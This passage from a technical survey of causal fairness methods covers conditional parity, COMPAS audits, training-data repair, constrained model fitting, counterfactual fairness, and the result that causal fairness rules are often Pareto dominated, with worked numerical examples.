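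*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) addresses the two main weaknesses of the New York data together. An analyst first assumes a level of discrimination in stops and uses it to account for the missing encounters. The analyst then tests how much the result would change if officers also met minority and white civilians in different circumstances. The paper finds a substantial racial disparity in the use of force at plausible levels of discrimination in stops. The analyst still has to decide which levels are plausible, and cannot determine this from the stop records.

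## Decision rules built to satisfy the condition

An auditor checks past decisions for conditional parity, while a developer can try to build it into a scoring model. The easiest way is to leave out the attribute, but this guarantees very little.

### Models that ignore the attribute

Suppose a model computes a prediction Ŷ from inputs V that do not include A. Any two people with the same V get the same prediction, so among people with the same V, group membership carries no further information about it:

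Ŷ ⊥ A | V

This is true of every such model, whatever data it learned from. It is also true for any longer covariate list that contains V. (If the model has a random element, that element must be unrelated to the group.) Conditional parity therefore restricts a model that ignores A only if the covariate list X leaves out some of the inputs. Write R for the omitted inputs. Then

P(Ŷ=y | A=a, X=x) = Σᵣ P(Ŷ=y | X=x, R=r) × P(R=r | A=a, X=x)

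The group appears only in the last factor. A gap arises when the model relies on R and the groups differ in R among people with the same X.

Whether COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, satisfies the condition depends on which covariates the analyst holds fixed. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so its scores satisfy the condition exactly if the analyst holds all its inputs fixed. In *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser used records from Broward County, Florida, and held only prior convictions and demographics such as age and sex fixed. They estimated that being Black multiplied the odds of a high score by 2.1. The tool's other inputs, which include family history and social status, could produce that ratio.

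In *Capuchin*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) compared Black and white defendants with the same prior convictions and severity of charge. The odds ratio for being labelled high risk by COMPAS was between 2 and 3.3, while the ratio for actual reoffending was only 1.1 to 1.4. They conclude that COMPAS overestimates the odds by a factor of nearly 2. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because cutting a risk estimate into "high" and "low" can exaggerate a small difference. If comparable Black and white defendants had risks of 52% and 48%, the odds ratio for reoffending would be about 1.2, but a perfectly accurate tool that labelled everyone above 50% as high risk would label all of the Black defendants and none of the white defendants.

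Leaving out the attribute can also preserve old discrimination. Suppose a bank trains a model on past decisions about 500 applicants from each group. As in the earlier examples, 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live in region 1. In both regions, the bank's officers approved group 1 at a rate 20 percentage points lower than group 0.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, group 0 | 60% | 40% | |
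| Officers, group 1 | 40% | 20% | −32 points |
| Model that never sees the group | 56% | 24% | −19 points |
| Model trained with the group, then averaged | 50% | 30% | −12 points |

The model without group membership as an input learns the average approval rate in each region. Region 2's rate is lower than it should be, because most of its applicants belong to the group that officers penalised. The model satisfies conditional parity given region, yet about 7 points of its overall gap come from the officers' penalty.

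The last row uses a remedy from Anthis and Veitch. The developer trains the model with group membership included, computes a prediction for each applicant as a member of each group, and averages the two predictions, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. This restores the 20-point difference due to region itself. So a developer may need to use group membership in training to remove its influence from the predictions.

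### Repairing the training data

Salimi and colleagues change the data rather than the learning method. The developer sorts the columns into admissible ones, through which the sensitive attribute is allowed to influence the label, and inadmissible ones. Their software then adds and deletes rows until the label is independent of the sensitive and inadmissible columns among people with the same values in the admissible columns. They prove that a classifier that closely reproduces the label rates in the repaired data is justifiably fair, the standard described earlier for admissible attributes. The method does not require a full causal graph.

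The simplest repair, called independent coupling, gives everyone in a stratum the stratum's overall rate. In a single income band it might look like this:

| | Approved before repair | Approved after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 60% (180 of 300) | 48% (144 of 300) |
| Group 1 | 30% (60 of 200) | 48% (96 of 200) |

The other two methods try to change less. One treats each stratum as a table of counts. Label and group are independent exactly when every row of the table is a multiple of the others, so the method looks for the closest table with that property. The other uses a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies a set of compulsory logical conditions and as many optional ones as it can. The compulsory conditions require that if a stratum contains two data rows, it also contains the row that combines the label of one with the inadmissible values of the other. The optional conditions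 are to keep each original row and add no new ones.

Real data contain repeated rows, so Salimi and colleagues number the copies before they apply the compulsory conditions. This makes the conditions stricter than independence. If a bank approved 100 of 400 applicants from group 0 and 50 of 200 from group 1, the approval rates are equal, but the numbered rows still violate the conditions because group 0 has a 100th approval and group 1 does not. The solver would then edit data that needed no repair, so their theorem that this procedure finds the smallest repair is false in general.

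The repairs were tested on Adult and on the COMPAS data with three kinds of classifier. In Adult, marital status was treated as inadmissible, partly because the income column reports household income for married people and the file contains more married men than married women. The MaxSAT repair, applied to only some of the conflicts, removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%. Dropping sex and marital status gave similar fairness with much lower accuracy.

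That advantage comes from incomplete repair. After an exact repair by independent coupling, the approval rate for any combination of columns equals the rate given the admissible columns alone, which is what a model trained only on those columns would learn. With enough data, the two approaches therefore give the same predictions. An exact repair is still useful to someone who must publish the whole dataset, but it doesn't avoid the loss of accuracy.

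The repair can also be stricter than the definition of fairness it is based on. In an example from Salimi and colleagues, a college admits every qualified applicant and nobody else, and half of each sex is qualified. Department A admits all 10 of its male applicants and 40 of its 50 female applicants, because all the men who apply there are qualified and 10 of the women are not. With department as the admissible variable, the college is justifiably fair but violates conditional parity, so the software would change its records. If the records included qualifications and the developer had not marked them admissible, an exact repair would remove their influence too.

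### Fitting a model under a constraint

Nabi and Shpitser keep the data and restrict the model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the causal paths along which the attribute must not affect the outcome, and write the effect along them as a formula that the data can estimate.
2. Set a lower and an upper limit, ε₁ and ε₂, close to "no effect".
3. Among all parameter values for which the estimated effect lies between ε₁ and ε₂, choose those that make the observed data most likely.
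4. To predict for a new person, use only the variables whose distribution the constraint left unchanged, and average over the rest.

Averaging is needed because new applicants come from the actual world, while the fitted model describes a fairer one. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), a follow-up, also presents prediction for new cases as a key difficulty. With the most direct estimator of the natural direct effect, the model can use a person's group and baseline covariates but must average over the mediator. If the mediator is prior convictions, a court would ignore a defendant's own record and rely on the pattern typical of people of the same race, age and sex. Two defendants with identical records could receive different predictions because of their race, which violates conditional parity given those records.

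In their experiment on reoffending, Nabi and Shpitser used a version of their method that assumes race is as good as randomly assigned and constrains only the outcome model. They allowed any effect of race through prior convictions and restricted its direct effect, which they measured as an odds ratio.

| Model | Direct effect of race | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.3 | 67.8% |
| Constrained | Limited to 0.95–1.05 | 66.4% |
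| Race left out | | 64.0% |

The constrained model was 2.4 points more accurate than the one without race, but it met a weaker standard. The limits apply to an average effect, so gaps at different numbers of prior convictions can cancel out. Some of the extra accuracy may come from such gaps, which a model without race cannot produce between defendants with the same inputs.

In a linear regression, setting both limits to zero is the same as deleting A from the equation, which causes the problem shown in the example of the bank's regions. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* extends the constraint to any collection of forbidden paths, but the developer has to specify more of the causal graph correctly as the constraint covers more paths.

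A hidden common cause can make the forbidden effect impossible to calculate. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the hidden cause or a good proxy, using bounds, or constraining a larger set of paths whose combined effect can be estimated. The last option works only if the effects along those paths all have the same sign, because opposite effects can offset each other. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect can be calculated, which they call "redefining success". They are right, because satisfying a constraint on the wrong graph guarantees nothing about the decisions people actually receive.

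### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Making the label independent of some columns can distort the relationships among the others. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, give an example from hiring for manual labour, where an employer prefers men regardless of strength. A repair that enforces only conditional independence may produce data in which every man is strong and every woman is weak. Strength then justifies all the hiring decisions, but the relationship between sex and strength in the data is implausible.

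One method first estimates what the data would look like if the sensitive attribute influenced the label only through admissible columns. Estimating all the columns jointly is infeasible, so it builds this estimate from small, overlapping sets of columns that carry a lot of information about each other. It then edits the records to match the estimate. The method also allows additional columns that are unrelated to the sensitive attribute, so a harmless predictor can keep its influence.

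Zheng and colleagues report strong fairness and little loss of accuracy on several benchmark datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. The developer does not have to supply a causal graph, but someone must categorize the columns correctly. The method also assumes that a causal graph exists and that the data satisfy faithfulness, meaning that no effects cancel exactly.

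*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) deals with columns that are hard to classify as fair or unfair to use. A postcode may reflect racial segregation, but it may also indicate that the town's only large factory is about to close, which matters to a lender. Test scores reflect family wealth, but a high score from a poor pupil may also indicate resilience, which no column records. The method adds a hidden variable that affects both the suspect column and the label, estimates it from the data, and blocks the suspect column's own influence on the label.

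The method assumes that the hidden variable is independent of the sensitive attribute. This is doubtful in the postcode example, because segregation usually gives different groups different local economies as well as different addresses. Zheng and colleagues prove that their placement of the hidden variable lets the data determine its parameters, apart from the labels of its categories and some exceptional cases. This result holds only if their model is correct, and it does not show that the variable represents resilience rather than, say, private tutoring that a poor family saved to pay for.

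### Counterfactual fairness and group conditions

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that each person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group, including all the effects of that change. A model that does not use A can fail this test, because changing A may change the model's inputs.

An auditor can sometimes check counterfactual fairness by testing conditional parity, because the two are equivalent under certain assumptions. Anthis and Veitch begin from the fact that a counterfactually fair predictor can use only the part of the inputs that the attribute does not affect. If that part is also unassociated with the attribute among people with the same legitimate covariates, every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies conditional parity. The converse requires faithfulness, under which a predictor that used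 anything the attribute affects would show a gap between the groups.

Anthis and Veitch also assume that the attribute has no causes in the graph and that, once the attribute is known, only the part of the inputs that it does not affect helps to predict the outcome. The equivalence further requires the legitimate covariates to stay the same when the attribute changes. Hiring purely by years of experience satisfies conditional parity given experience, but it is not counterfactually fair if sex affects how much experience people acquire, because some women would have had more experience as men.

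Other causal graphs lead to other group fairness conditions. Suppose a bank has records only for people who chose to apply there, and both their finances and their group influenced that choice. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to calibration, meaning that people with the same prediction repay at the same rate in both groups.

### Rules that every stakeholder would reject

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, ask what happens when a decision-maker adopts causal fairness as a design rule. In their main example, a college with limited places cares about how many of its students graduate and how many come from an underrepresented group. The value of admitting an applicant with characteristics x is

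u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if in the underrepresented group, otherwise 0)

Stakeholders may disagree about λ, the weight on diversity, as long as none gives it a negative value. A rule is strongly Pareto dominated if every stakeholder prefers another rule that uses no more places. Here that means the other rule produces more graduates and admits more members of the underrepresented group.

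The theorem covers counterfactual fairness, its path-specific versions, and two standards that compare admission rates among people with the same potential outcomes. For almost every population, every rule that satisfies one of these is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" means, roughly, that a population drawn at random from a smooth range of possibilities would have no chance of being an exception. The main conditions are:

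- Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group.
- Applicants' values vary continuously, so that no large cluster of people has exactly the same value.
- Each group includes some applicants worth admitting.

An efficient rule ranks applicants within each group and admits those above a threshold, so two groups have two thresholds. The number of places and one fairness equation are generally enough to determine both, so any further fairness equation could hold only by coincidence.

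Equations can be counted the same way for ordinary group conditions. Statistical parity adds one equation, so an efficient rule can satisfy it, while conditional parity adds one for every stratum. Suppose a college has 200 places and 400 applicants, 100 from each group at city schools and 100 from each at rural schools. At city schools, members of group 0 have a 90% chance of graduating and members of group 1 have a 50% chance. At rural schools, the figures are reversed.

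| Rule that fills all 200 places | Expected graduates | Group 1 admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule with conditional parity given type of school | 140 | 100 |
| All applicants with a 90% chance | 180 | 100 |
| The same, with 10 places moved to group 1 at city schools | 176 | 110 |

The last rule does better than conditional parity on both goals. The middle rule admits half of each group, so it satisfies statistical parity and produces the most graduates possible.

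In their simulation, Nilforoshan and colleagues generated 100,000 applicants. Race affected educational opportunity, which affected both preparation for college and test scores, and the admissions committee saw only race and test scores. The best rule under each causal definition of fairness produced fewer graduates and less diversity than some available alternative. The only rule that satisfied counterfactual fairness, or a path-specific version that disallowed the effect of race on test scores through education, was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance.

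This follows from the case of the applicant with the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires her chance to equal the average chance across all the scores she might have had as a member of the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it is the maximum. So if every score was possible for her, everyone in the other group must have that same highest chance, and the same argument in reverse extends this to everyone in her own group. If the committee also saw applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit by age but still not by test score.

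The lottery result depends on how race changes scores. If race lowered every score in one group by exactly 50 points, a threshold 50 points lower for that group would be fair. The lottery result also requires the fairness condition to hold for every combination of race and test score. Nabi and Shpitser impose their condition on a broader average and so avoid the lottery, although their kind of rule is still usually dominated.

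Efficient rules can sometimes satisfy one weaker standard, which requires that the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that efficient rules cannot satisfy it in a common case, where the underrepresented group has lower graduation rates and the chances of graduating follow beta distributions, a family of regular, often bell-like curves.

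### What defenders of equal treatment can reply

The theorem applies to stakeholders who judge a rule by the total value of the people it admits. It does not apply to someone who thinks it wrong in itself to treat two similar applicants differently because of race. For that person, 36 extra graduates may not justify applying different standards to applicants from the same school. This position is coherent, but it leaves some people worse off, possibly including members of the group the rule was meant to protect. It is also a poor defence of the lottery, which ignores everything applicants have achieved.

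A more practical reply is that the better rules generally use a separate threshold for each group. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard, an American college can hardly adopt a rule with openly different thresholds by race, even though such a rule would serve its goals better.

Defenders can also question the data behind the goals. Nilforoshan and colleagues assume that the college knows each applicant's true chance of graduating, but real records may be biased. Anthis and Veitch prove that, under certain kinds of selection bias, the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one in the unbiased population. They tested this on versions of the Adult dataset with an invented attribute and added biases. When they corrupted the labels of one group, a case their proof does not cover, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the corrupted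 data (77% against 83%) but more accurate on clean data (82% against 80%). In the two selection cases, the predictors' accuracy on clean data differed by 1 point or less. An apparent loss of accuracy from fairness can therefore be an artefact of bad records, but a developer has to know what is wrong with the records before relying on this.

The theorem establishes that a better rule exists, but not how much better it is. It concerns exact fairness, and a rule that allows a small gap may lose little or nothing. Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints, state the goals openly and choose the rule with the best expected results. They acknowledge that this requires estimates of the effects of decisions and agreement on how much each goal matters. A college that has neither may reasonably prefer approximate conditional parity, which outsiders can check from its records, provided it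 also calculates how many graduates and how much diversity it would lose under the rule.
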